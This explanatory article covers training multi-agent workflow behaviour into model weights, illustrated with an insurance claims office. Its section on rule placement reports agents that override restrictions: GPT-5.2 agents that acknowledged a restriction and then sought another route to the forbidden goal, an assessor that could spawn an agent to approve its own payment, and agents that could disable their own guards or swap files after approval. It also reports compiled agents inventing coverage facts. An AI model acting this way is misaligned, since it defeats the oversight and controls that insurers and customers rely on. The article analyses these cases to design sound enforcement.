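# Training multi-agent workflow behaviour into model weights

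## Agents, workflows and the ways of training them

Training multi-agent workflow behaviour into model weights is a family of methods that train language models to carry out a group procedure without software or written instructions to lead them through it. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output, and training adjusts them. Developers who want several models to work together usually leave the weights unchanged. They write a prompt for each model and software that passes messages between the models and checks their replies.

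Developers have two reasons to move some of this workflow behaviour into the weights, cost and reliability. A trained model can work without software that feeds it instructions at every turn, and *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) reports that this cuts costs by two orders of magnitude. Reliability can suffer because the models in a workflow have usually learned to answer alone, so a model that writes answers never adapts to the model that checks them, as Zeng, Wu and colleagues point out in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026). The worry is that a model trained on the workflow is hard to inspect. It follows its procedure "through learned statistical regularities rather than explicit instruction", so the running system has no written rule for an auditor to read.

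### A claims office with three agents

Suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen and the customer claims £4,200 from a home insurer. Three agents handle the claim. An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, usually with tools, towards a goal. The intake agent talks to the customer, collects the policy number, the date of the leak and some photographs, and opens a file. The assessor reads the terms of the cover, looks up repair prices and proposes a payment. The reviewer checks the proposal against the terms and approves it or sends it back with objections. Together they form a multi-agent system, which is any set of agents that exchange messages or divide a task. All three may run on the same model and differ only in their prompts.

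An agent's role consists of its duties and limits. For example, the intake agent gathers facts but may not promise money, and the assessor proposes a sum but may not pay it. The protocol specifies who may send what to whom, in what form and in what order. In this office, the intake agent must send the assessor a form with fixed fields, the assessor may write only to the reviewer, and no payment may go out before the reviewer approves. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, reasoning and actions on one task.

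A language model on its own only turns text into text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the minimum software that must surround it: a loop that gives the model a prompt, carries out the action the model writes, returns the result and repeats. Engineers call the surrounding software the harness, a recent use of the word. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the term "harness engineering" to February 2026 and uses the formula agent = model + harness.

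Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for a harness. It must run a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result. It must give the model tools that can change something outside the model. It must select what enters the model's context (the text it can read at one time) according to what the task needs. And it must have at least one control that works whatever the model outputs. A cap on the number of tool calls meets this last condition, as would a payment tool that stays locked until the file carries the reviewer's approval. A log entry doesn't meet it, because logging an action doesn't stop it.

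The harness can matter as much as the model. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-5.4-mini on a benchmark of command-line tasks under different versions of the same harness design. The model solved 36.0 per cent of the tasks when program code controlled the run and 57.3 per cent when it received the design as instructions written in plain language. Part of the gap may arise because an automated search had produced the code version for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6.

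The orchestrator decides which step or agent comes next. It can be a short program that always runs intake, then assessment, then review. It can also be another agent, which reads the claim and might skip the photographs for a £40 kettle or call in a second assessor for a house fire. The main distinction in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* is between "workflows", in which code fixes the path in advance, and "agents", in which the model directs its own process. Macedo applies "orchestrator" only to a fixed sequence of steps. Many researchers call any arrangement of agents with set roles a workflow, even if a model writes the plan. When the assessor and the reviewer pass a proposal back and forth until the reviewer is satisfied, they form what Anthropic calls an evaluator-optimizer workflow.

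### How such groups fail

The most widely used catalogue of failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks and found failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent, often with little gain over a single agent. Six expert annotators took part in the analysis, which sorted the failures into 14 modes under three headings. Their collection of records grew to 1,642. The names of the modes below are theirs, and the illustrations apply the modes to the claims office.

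| Heading | Failure mode | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobey task specification | The assessor prices a whole new kitchen when the claim is for the floor |
| | Disobey role specification | The intake agent tells the customer that the insurer will pay |
| | Step repetition | The intake agent asks again for a policy number it already has |
| | Loss of conversation history | The assessor falls back on a repair quote that the customer has since corrected |
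| | Unaware of termination conditions | Assessor and reviewer go on exchanging messages after the approval |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | The exchange starts afresh halfway through and the progress disappears |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | A photograph is too dark to read and the assessor guesses |
| | Task derailment | The assessor drifts into advice on plumbing |
| | Information withholding | The intake agent hears of an earlier leak and leaves it out of the form |
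| | Ignored other agent's input | The reviewer cites an exclusion and the assessor resubmits the same sum |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | The assessor reasons that a £250 excess applies, then proposes the full £4,200 |
| Verification | Premature termination | The file closes before the repair bill arrives |
| | No or incomplete verification | The reviewer checks the arithmetic and skips the terms |
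| | Incorrect verification | The reviewer checks the terms and passes a claim that they exclude |

An agent disobeys its role specification when it fails to keep to the duties and limits of its assigned role and starts to behave like another agent. Doing work that belongs to another agent's role is called role overstepping. Cemri and colleagues saw disobedience of this kind in ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, where the chief product officer agent sometimes made decisions that belonged to the chief executive. Disobeying the role specification was among the rarest of the 14 failure modes, and step repetition was the most common. This count treats all failures alike, though a false promise of £4,200 harms a customer more than having to type a policy number twice.

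The failure rates come from models far behind those of late 2026, but researchers still use the list of failure modes to classify new failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that gave a confident probability even though its later stages never checked that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. This is a verification failure of the kind Cemri and colleagues described. Their list has limits, however, because the systems they studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that step repetition, conversation reset and loss of history do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own private context, as might be the case if the insurer's assessor had to deal with a building firm's agent.

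Better prompts and stricter harnesses can address some of these failures. Cemri and colleagues also name targeted training, which changes the model's weights, as a possible remedy.

### Learning from examples

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the weights determine those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model with examples of the desired output. If x is the context (the prompt, say, and the customer's last message) and y is the reply the model ought to give, the training loss is

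L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For each token of the good reply, the formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, given the preceding text. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total. After enough examples in which the intake agent answers "Will you pay?" by explaining that a colleague decides, the model gives a high probability to similar replies, even when the customer's wording appears in none of the examples.

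Another model often writes the training examples. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher, which can be a whole system. The insurer could run ten thousand old claims through its three agents, keep the trajectories that ended in the right decision, and fine-tune one model on them to handle a claim from first message to final decision. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* starts from a flowchart instead. An orchestrator steers conversations along every valid path through the chart, and the student trains on those conversations. Once trained, the student runs without the orchestrator.

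Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each fine-tuned version is as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the fact that a model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. They freeze each original matrix W₀ and add a correction, which they build from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. A square matrix of side 12,288, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B at rank 4 together hold 98,304, about 1,500 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, and the file they stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes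 to 35 megabytes.

This suits a group of agents because the insurer can keep one frozen model and three small add-ons, called adapters, for intake, assessment and review, and swap in the one for the next step. It can also merge an adapter into the frozen weights, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

### Learning from rewards

Unlike fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning doesn't need good examples, only a way to score attempts. The model tries a task, and a program or another model gives the result a number called the reward. Training then makes the better-scoring behaviour more probable. The insurer could score decisions against an archive of settled claims, with a reward of 1 if the model's decision matches the settled one and 0 if not. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which is unrelated to an insurance policy.

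A raw reward is a poor guide, because a 1 on an easy claim means less than a 1 on a hard one. What training needs is the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than one should have expected. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the expected score with a second model, typically about as large as the first, and training that model takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second model. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

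Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group.

Say the model makes eight attempts at the burst-pipe claim and gets five right. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), about 0.484. A correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77, and a wrong one (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29. The eight advantages sum to zero, so training only shifts probability from the wrong attempts to the right ones.

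Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on tasks that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias. If seven of eight attempts are correct, the single failure gets an advantage of −2.65, about twice the penalty in the first case. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that claim.

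For each token in an attempt, GRPO then divides the probability the updated model gives it by the probability the model gave it when it made the attempt, and multiplies that ratio by the advantage. Training raises this product, which makes the tokens of good attempts more likely and those of bad attempts less likely. To keep the changes small, a clipping rule removes any further gain once the ratio passes a set limit, for instance 20 per cent above the old probability in a good attempt. GRPO also applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself, although some teams, including Zeng and colleagues, leave it out. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers to each mathematics question, while Zeng and colleagues ran each workflow eight times per problem.

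*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO, in its usual form for agents, gives every token the model wrote in a trajectory the same advantage. If the intake agent asks for the policy number twice and the claim still ends in the right decision, the needless question gets the same +0.77 as the rest. Working out which step or which agent deserves the reward is called credit assignment. *DeepSeekMath* already tried one approach, which scores each step of a solution separately and credits each token with the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This requires a judge that can score single steps, and credit assignment becomes harder when the intake agent, assessor and reviewer all share one reward.

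## Where a rule can sit: in the prompt, in outside code or in the weights

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make some outputs more probable and others less, but a rule such as "The assessor may not approve its own payment" allows no exceptions. The principle behind this rule, separation of duties, is centuries older than computing (Jing, 2026, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*). The insurer can put the rule in three places. It can write the rule into the assessor's prompt, program the payment tool to reject any approval from the agent that proposed the sum, or train the assessor until it sends every proposal to the reviewer without a reminder.

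### What counts as trained in

A prompted rule is text in the model's context, and the harness must supply it again for every claim because prompting doesn't change the weights. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) sorts methods by this difference, into those that leave knowledge outside the weights and those that move it in. An enforced rule is a software check that can block an action whatever the model writes. A trained-in rule acts through the weights alone. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) counts moving text into the weights as successful when the model behaves as if the text were still in its context.

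Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, turn this standard into a training loss. A teacher model reads the rule c and the case x. A student model reads only x and writes a reply y. At each token of the reply, training compares the probabilities that the two models give to whatever could come next:

L = average over cases and replies of (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

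Here |y| is the length of the reply. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they match. Suppose the next token decides whether the assessor sends its £4,200 proposal to the reviewer or approves it. The teacher, with the rule in its prompt, assigns a probability of 98 per cent to sending and 2 per cent to approving. The untrained student assigns 60 and 40 per cent. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.98) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.02), or about 0.90. After training, the student assigns 95 and 5 per cent, and the divergence is about 0.02.

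One test used a safety prompt for classifying harmful content. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, classified 30.7 per cent of the test items correctly with no prompt and 69.5 per cent with the safety prompt. After training, it reached 83.1 per cent with no prompt.

The same comparison can define when a rule is trained in. For a given range of cases, a model with no text of the rule in its context and no outside check must follow the rule about as often as a prompted model would. The context must also be free of hints, such as a payment tool named "request_second_signature", which reveals much of the rule. Attributing the result to a particular round of training also requires the figure from before that round, like the 30.7 per cent above. Because the definition uses a rate, an absolute prohibition can count as trained in even if the model occasionally breaks it.

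### One rule in three places

The three locations differ in whether the behaviour survives when someone removes the instruction, whether it holds when a new instruction conflicts with it, and whether the forbidden action can still take effect. A conflicting instruction could be a note in the claim file that the reviewer is ill, so assessors approve their own payments today.

| Where the rule is | Someone deletes the instruction | The note conflicts with the rule | Can the assessor's own approval release the money? |
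|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The rule is gone | Either may win | Yes |
| Outside code | Nothing changes | The rule wins, since the check ignores the note | Only through a gap in the check or false data |
| Weights | The behaviour stays, at the rate that training reached | Either may win | Yes |

One line of a prompt can make a large difference. In *Harness as an Asset*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4o engineering requirements that contradicted one another. The model was right 90 per cent of the time when the prompt included a hint to check for a paradox, and never right without the hint. A rule can also fail while it is still in the prompt. When Zhang added unrelated material to the requirements, Claude Opus 4, which like GPT-4o is now an old model, broke the same safety limit in all 20 runs.

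Jing's test of prompted rules is more recent and closer to the insurer's problem. Three models from different families received a system prompt that demanded explicit approval before any dangerous operation, and each ruled on 150 cases five times. They let the operation go ahead in 349 of 447 readable decisions on dangerous operations (78.1 per cent). One model took the words "please execute this" for approval and let every dangerous operation through. The other two asked for confirmation of harmless deletions. The models judged actions that someone else proposed, so the figure measures how badly they applied an approval rule, which may differ from how often they would break one themselves. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) reach the same view by argument in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They argue that an instruction makes a violation less likely but cannot stop the action if the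 agent goes ahead.

Jing's alternative puts a gate between the agent and the computer it works on. Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and can be used only once. For a given action and policy, the gate's decision is the same whichever model proposed the action. The full system, which also confined the agent to a restricted part of the computer, cut the share of attacks that took effect from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent. Without that confinement, the figure was 30.8 per cent. As a side effect, 11.1 per cent of legitimate tasks also failed to get through.

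Checks in code also have gaps. Jing's first version checked only the description of an approved action, so an agent could swap the file afterwards. In the claims office, the reviewer would approve £420 and the tool would pay £4,200. A plain list of permissions is also too weak if agents swap roles between claims, because the check then depends on who proposed the particular payment. Kaptein and colleagues point out that ordinary access control hardly ever takes earlier actions into account. Exact code doesn't protect against false records either. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes the verdict an agent gets after falsifying the data it passes on as "deterministic and false".

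The assessor might also get around separation of duties by starting another agent and letting it approve the claim. Jing mentions this possibility but does not test it. *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents, lets an agent grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. Under this rule, the insurer would still have to make sure that the assessor has no approval right to pass on.

If the rule is in the weights, deleting the prompt does no harm. It is harder to predict what happens when a new instruction in the prompt conflicts with the rule. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the mildest case, in which the new instruction is the same text that training had moved into the weights. In 8 of 14 configurations, the trained model did worse with the text restored, and it often failed in cases it had got right without the text. This happens because the training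 loss covers only the model's behaviour without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift. Penalising the difference between the two behaviours cut such reversals by 7.2 percentage points on average. The study used small models on medical questions, content classification, games and mathematics, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. Still, if an instruction that agrees with the training can disrupt the trained behaviour, the note about the sick reviewer might too.

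Only the model's own probabilities keep the assessor from calling the payment tool before a claim is reviewed. If the assessor failed to wait for review once in 1,000 claims, an insurer with 200,000 claims a year would pay 200 unreviewed claims annually.

### Five things that training can move

Training could move at least five parts of the claims office's workflow into the weights: the order of steps, the division of roles, the habit of checking, the message format and the prohibitions. Training a model on one of these parts does not teach it the others.

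*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* moves the order of steps into the model's weights. Its insurance flowchart has 55 steps from intake to settlement, each assigned to either "the agent" or "the user". A single model collects the documents, decides on the cover and negotiates the sum, so the system has no second party to approve anything, however well the model learns the order.

Training a model to check its own work doesn't supply that second party. Some methods train a model on its own mistakes and their corrections, so that it learns to find and repair errors. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent training, calls this reflection and treats it separately from collaboration between agents. An assessor trained this way may propose better sums and still approve them itself. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends a separate checker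 because whoever produces the work should not approve it. Separate roles don't guarantee checking, though, since a reviewer can stay within its role and pass every claim unread.

Correct formatting is the easiest thing to mistake for following the rules. In Zhang's example, a driving system sends a message with every field in the right place, but it sets a speed of 120 km/h in heavy rain. The insurer's equivalent is a correctly formatted payment form that names the assessor as the approver.

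Prohibitions are hard to teach from good examples, because the record of a properly handled claim shows only what the agents did, not what they were forbidden to do. A model trained on thousands of claims in which review came before payment learns the usual order. But it may still pay first when a customer threatens to sue unless the money arrives within the hour, if its training included no such cases. Sang and colleagues rank behaviours similarly in their forecast of what will move into weights. They expect output formatting to move quickly and collaboration and reflection to take longer, and they class safety and alignment as long-term problems.

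### Hard cases

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, replaces groups of three or four agents with one model that works through all their roles in a single call. This used 54 per cent fewer tokens on average, with about the same accuracy. Li calls the roles "internalized", but they are prompted rules, because the role descriptions are text in the prompt and the weights never change. Li also says that one model cannot replace agents in this way when they depend on private information, opposed aims or independent sampling. A reviewer that is useful because it has not seen the assessor's reasoning would lose that advantage if one model performed both roles in the same call.

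A model can also learn to obey whatever role its prompt assigns. The general disposition to stay within a role is then in the weights, while the limits of each role are in the prompt. Without the prompt, the model has no information that it is the assessor and is not allowed to approve payments. Anyone who can rewrite the role description can turn the assessor into a reviewer, and the better the training worked, the more reliably the model will follow the new role and approve payments.

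A trained classifier can read each proposed payment and block suspicious ones. Its weights are separate from the assessor's, so if the payment tool acts on its decisions, the rule is enforced from outside the assessor. The classifier's judgement is still as fallible as any other trained behaviour, so *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* ranks a model that acts as judge well below a fixed test in code. The check must also run outside the agent's reach. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent that can write code may be able to switch off a guard inside its own program.

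Engineers can also alter a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs. This doesn't add text to the prompt or change the weights. The effect lasts only as long as the software applies the change, so it isn't a trained-in rule. The change makes the forbidden approval less likely but doesn't block it, so it isn't enforcement either.

### Who argues for which place

In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Simon Dennis and colleagues argue that "persistent structure belongs in the weights, transient state belongs in the prompt". Besides costing less, they argue, a trained model can take the whole procedure into account, whereas an orchestrator shows the model only the current step. Sang and colleagues add the historical argument that statistical learning replaced hand-made rules and learned features replaced hand-made ones. They define the older kind of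 agent as a = f(π), where π is the model and f is the surrounding pipeline that constrains its action. In the newer kind, the agent is π itself. Taken literally, that leaves no f to stop a payment, but Sang and colleagues expect the surrounding system to keep managing agents' identities and authorisation.

Zhang argues instead for keeping rules outside the weights, because weights can drift and later fine-tuning can override what they hold, while an assertion in Python stays the same. CAAF, the framework in *Harness as an Asset*, keeps its rules in files that neither agents nor ordinary users can change while the system runs, and a board must approve any relaxation. This guards against tampering but not against mistakes, and Zhang concedes that the system will follow a badly written rule just as reliably. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) also lean towards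 external rules for consequential actions. They would keep stable, general abilities in the weights and put whatever changes often or needs an audit outside them. Kaptein and colleagues want a run-time check that considers everything the agent has done so far. *SARC* (2026) examines where in an agent's loop software can enforce each kind of constraint.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that better training will not make outside checks unnecessary, because training shapes what a model does by default and an operator needs control precisely when the default fails. They tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 on 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction. The agent continued on the forbidden course in 63 per cent of the tasks, and in 58 or 59 per cent when given additional safety instructions and tools. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another route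 to the same goal. Because the agent received the restrictions as text, these results are evidence that general safety training does not ensure that a model obeys a prompted rule. They do not show how well a model would keep a rule that developers had trained into it for one job.

The disagreement is partly about how often rules change. Dennis and colleagues put retraining at 30 to 50 minutes on eight high-end processors, which is a short delay for a procedure that changes once a quarter but a long one for a fraud warning that arrives in the middle of the day. It is also about what code can express. "The approver must differ from the proposer" takes one line of code, but no one can write "assess the damage fairly" as an assertion, and Zhang accepts that the framework gives no guarantee for such rules.

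The two sides have also tested different things. Dennis and colleagues moved the order of steps and scored conversations on five qualities, including task success and naturalness, but none of the five measures forbidden actions. Zhang's experiments concern hard limits, such as whether a car can stop within the visible distance. The assessor's rule is a hard limit, though the model that has to follow it may have learned the rest of its job from examples.

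## Training one model to carry out a scripted procedure

Insurance claims, travel bookings and support calls often follow a script. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Simon Dennis and colleagues train one small model on such a script until it can hold the whole conversation alone. They call this compiling, after the software compilers that translate a program once, before it runs, instead of interpreting it line by line.

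The same group wrote two companion papers. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compares an orchestrator with a prompt that contains the full procedure. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether LoRA can replace full fine-tuning. The authors mostly list the company i14 as their affiliation, and Dennis also lists the University of Melbourne. Much of the evidence on compiling therefore comes from one company's team, though the papers report enough numbers for readers to check many of their claims.

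### From flowchart to weights

A developer first draws the procedure as a directed graph:

F = (N, E, n₀, T)

N is the set of nodes. Each node is one turn of the conversation, with a speaker (the agent or the customer) and a prompt template for what the speaker should do. E is the set of edges that lead from one node to the next, some of which carry a condition. The conversation starts at n₀ and ends at one of the terminal nodes in T, such as success, abandonment or escalation. A node where the agent must choose between several edges is called a decision hub. For example, after a customer sends in documents, one edge leads to assessing cover if the file is complete, and another leads back to requesting the missing papers.

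Next, a program picks a path through the graph and a set of details, such as the type of claim and the customer's personality. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, writes the conversation along that path one turn at a time. At each node it reads the template and everything said so far. The finished text is dialogue without node names or conditions, so the small model has to infer the branching from the conversations.

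The developer then fine-tunes all the small model's weights on these conversations. Once deployed, the compiled model runs without an orchestrator and receives a one-line prompt such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant".

The team compiled three procedures into open Qwen models with 3 or 8 billion weights (3B or 8B). The Zoom procedure covers technical support for the video-call program. The path counts exclude loops.

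| Procedure | Nodes | Decision hubs | Paths | Training conversations | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 3 | 86 | 1,912 | Qwen 2.5 3B |
| Zoom support | 14 | 3 | 60 | 6,264 | Qwen3-8B |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 6 | 2,381 | 2,700 | Qwen3-8B |

The travel model was trained on about 22 conversations per path, and the insurance model on just over one. If the program had picked insurance paths uniformly at random, about a third would never have appeared in training. Many paths share long sequences of steps, so the model may handle a path it wasn't trained on, but it would probably make more mistakes on rare combinations of branches.

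*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* describes three systems that used this idea before it was called compiling. In SimpleTOD (2020), one model replaced the separate modules that a dialogue system used to work out what the user meant, choose an action and write the reply. The model predicted all three as a single sequence. FireAct (2023) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on records of GPT-4 reasoning and using tools, which improved its results on a question-answering benchmark by 77 per cent. WorkflowLLM (2024) trained an 8B model on 106,000 examples of workflows that call other programs. None of the three measured how much money compiling saves or how long it takes to retrain the model when the procedure changes.

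### Three procedures, two judges

For each procedure, every system talked to 200 simulated customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers without seeing the flowchart. Two other systems, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, served as baselines for the compiled models. The first used an orchestrator built with LangGraph, a popular software library for orchestrators. It showed the model only the current node's template and called the model again at each decision hub to choose the next arrow. The second had no orchestrator and kept the entire flowchart in its prompt, which took about 4,000 tokens for insurance. The travel comparison also included an orchestrator running the same 3B model without fine-tuning. This is the cleanest test of compiling because the model size stays the same.

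Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on task success, accurate use of what the customer said, consistency, handling of changes and ambiguity, and naturalness. The same model had also written the training conversations, played the customers and powered two of the competitors. Models tend to give higher scores to text like their own, so the team had GPT-4.1 score the conversations again. A conversation counted as a failure if Claude gave it 3 or less for task success. The failure rates for putting the flowchart in the prompt come from Dennis and colleagues' paper on prompting, and the paper on compiling leaves them out of its own comparison of failures.

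| Procedure | System | Task success, Claude as judge | Task success, GPT-4.1 as judge | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Compiled 3B | 4.11 | 4.34 | 5.5% |
| | Orchestrated 3B | 3.93 | – | 4.5% |
| | Orchestrated Claude | 4.17 | 4.69 | 24% |
| | Flowchart in Claude's prompt | 4.53 | 4.88 | 11.5% |
| Zoom | Compiled 8B | 4.50 | 4.49 | 11% |
| | Orchestrated Claude | 4.62 | 4.60 | 9% |
| | Flowchart in Claude's prompt | 4.92 | 4.86 | 0.5% |
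| Insurance | Compiled 8B | 4.47 | 4.16 | 9% |
| | Orchestrated Claude | 4.42 | 4.64 | 17% |
| | Flowchart in Claude's prompt | 4.78 | 4.79 | 5% |

On the same 3B model, compiling raised task success from 3.93 to 4.11 and also improved consistency, handling of changes and naturalness by statistically significant margins. But the compiled model failed about as often as the orchestrated one, with 11 failures in 200 conversations compared with 9. Chance easily explains that difference.

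The comparison with the much larger Claude depends on the judge. On insurance, Claude rated the compiled model and the orchestrator equally, while GPT-4.1 rated the orchestrator almost half a point higher on task success. On travel, the compiled model's best result was for accurate use of the customer's information, where Claude gave it 4.75 and the orchestrator 4.21, but GPT-4.1 gave it 4.12 and the orchestrator 4.72.

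The 24 per cent failure rate is just as fragile. GPT-4.1 gave the travel orchestrator an average of 4.69 out of 5 for task success, 0.31 below the maximum. A failed conversation, with a score of 3 or less, falls at least 2 points short, so by GPT-4.1's scores the orchestrator can have failed in at most 15.5 per cent of conversations.

Both judges gave their highest marks for task success to Claude with the flowchart in its prompt. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* reports that the 8B models reached 87 to 98 per cent of that system's quality. On Zoom support, however, the compiled model failed 22 times and the prompted model once. Scores there were lowest for accurate use of information, which the authors attribute to the small model's more limited general knowledge, something a flowchart cannot supply.

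Dennis and colleagues conclude from the prompted system's better results that orchestrators have become unnecessary for conversations with a fixed procedure. They exclude workflows that use tools, combine several models or run on weaker models. An insurer's claims workflow would probably be excluded, because it needs tools to look up policies and make payments.

### Wrong turns without a router

The compiled model is also said to have zero routing failures "by construction", which is true only because it has no router. At a decision hub, the model still has to judge whether the file is complete, and it can misjudge. In an orchestrated system, such a mistake leaves a record because the program stores which arrow it took. A compiled model that moves on too early writes the next sentence to the customer without separately recording the decision.

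*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* attributes the frontier orchestrator's 24 per cent failure rate on travel to routing errors. The paper on prompting gives examples of such errors, in which the system jumps to an ending before the customer has what they need, or circles between assessing the request and asking for more information. In insurance, if the router assigns a claim the wrong type at intake, the system asks the wrong questions and then makes the wrong decision on cover. But the orchestrated 3B model, whose route was also chosen from outside at every turn, failed in only 4.5 per cent of travel conversations. Claude with the flowchart in its prompt had no router and failed in 11.5 per cent. The use of a router therefore cannot by itself explain the 24 per cent. The cause may be how the frontier orchestrator chose which arrows to follow in the flowchart, or how the judge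 marked its conversations.

None of the reported measures shows which path the compiled model took. Task success comes closest, because its definition mentions correct handling at each decision point, but a judge gives only one overall mark per conversation. The LoRA study does not trace paths either. Dennis and colleagues infer from low marks that the weaker models reached an ending by skipping hubs or stopping too soon.

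Developers could check finished conversations directly against the graph. A person or a model could label each turn with its node, and a short program could then test whether E contains an arrow for every move and whether that arrow's condition held. This would give the share of conversations with no forbidden move. Developers could also measure how reliable the labels are by labelling the training conversations and comparing the results with their true paths, which are already known.

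In one of the paper's sample conversations, a customer reports a stolen car. As soon as the compiled agent has a name and a policy number, it tells the customer that the policy covers theft, and it offers to authorise a rental car before it has the vehicle's identification number. In the procedure, document collection comes before the decision on cover. The early assurance might be a permitted policy check or a skipped stage, and the judge's score of 5 for task success doesn't show which.

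In the same conversation, the compiled agent told the customer that the policy paid for a rental car at up to $40 a day, although it had no policy database. The orchestrated agent, given the same scenario, said $50. The authors criticise the orchestrated agent for handing the customer to a senior specialist who did not exist. They gave the compiled agent a higher mark, although it promised to email an authorisation letter within the hour and no system would have sent one.

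In the travel example, two friends want to see a festival in Japan. The compiled agent recommends late May or early June for Kyoto's Gion Festival, which takes place in July. The judge also gave this conversation a 5 for task success. The accuracy criterion covers only what the customer has said, so an agent can invent facts about the world without losing marks on that criterion.

### What it costs to run and to change

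Cost is the strongest argument for compiling. Claude with the flowchart in its prompt cost 128 times as much per conversation as the compiled model for travel, 296 times as much for Zoom and 462 times as much for insurance. Each figure is the product of two savings.

The first saving is a lower price per token. The calculation assumes an A100, a data-centre processor, at $2.50 an hour. Serving 64 requests at once, it can process about 15,000 input tokens a second or generate about 3,000 output tokens a second. That works out to roughly $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.23 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 and $15, about 65 times as much. The second saving is that the compiled model uses fewer tokens, because it does not process the flowchart again on every turn. This halves the token count for travel and cuts it to about a seventh for insurance.

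These prices assume that the processor is always busy. A reserved processor costs $60 a day even if no customer calls, so it would have to handle 60,000 travel conversations a day to match the paper's price of $0.0010 each. An insurer with 200,000 claims a year has about 550 a day. Dennis and colleagues price an insurance conversation with the flowchart in the prompt at $0.223, so this insurer would pay about $122 a day for prompting, compared with $60 for its own processor. Compiling would cut the bill by about half, rather than by a factor of 462. Below about 270 claims a day, prompting would be cheaper unless the processor had other work to do.

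The two papers also give different prices for the prompted travel system, $0.133 per conversation in one and $0.103 in the other. The lower figure would reduce the travel ratio from 128 to about 100.

Speed follows a similar pattern. An insurance conversation took the compiled model an average of 43 seconds of computing and waiting time, compared with 53 seconds for the system with the flowchart in its prompt and 121 seconds for the orchestrated Claude. For travel, the compiled model was the slowest of the three because it had learned to ask one question at a time and needed more turns.

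When the procedure changes, the developer has to train the model again from the start. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, the full cycle takes 30 to 50 minutes: 15 to 30 minutes to generate about 1,600 conversations, 10 to 15 minutes to fine-tune on eight H200 processors, and about 5 minutes to test the result on 50 scenarios. With one A100, the cycle takes three to four hours. Compiling the procedure for the first time costs $50 to $80, mostly for generating the conversations.

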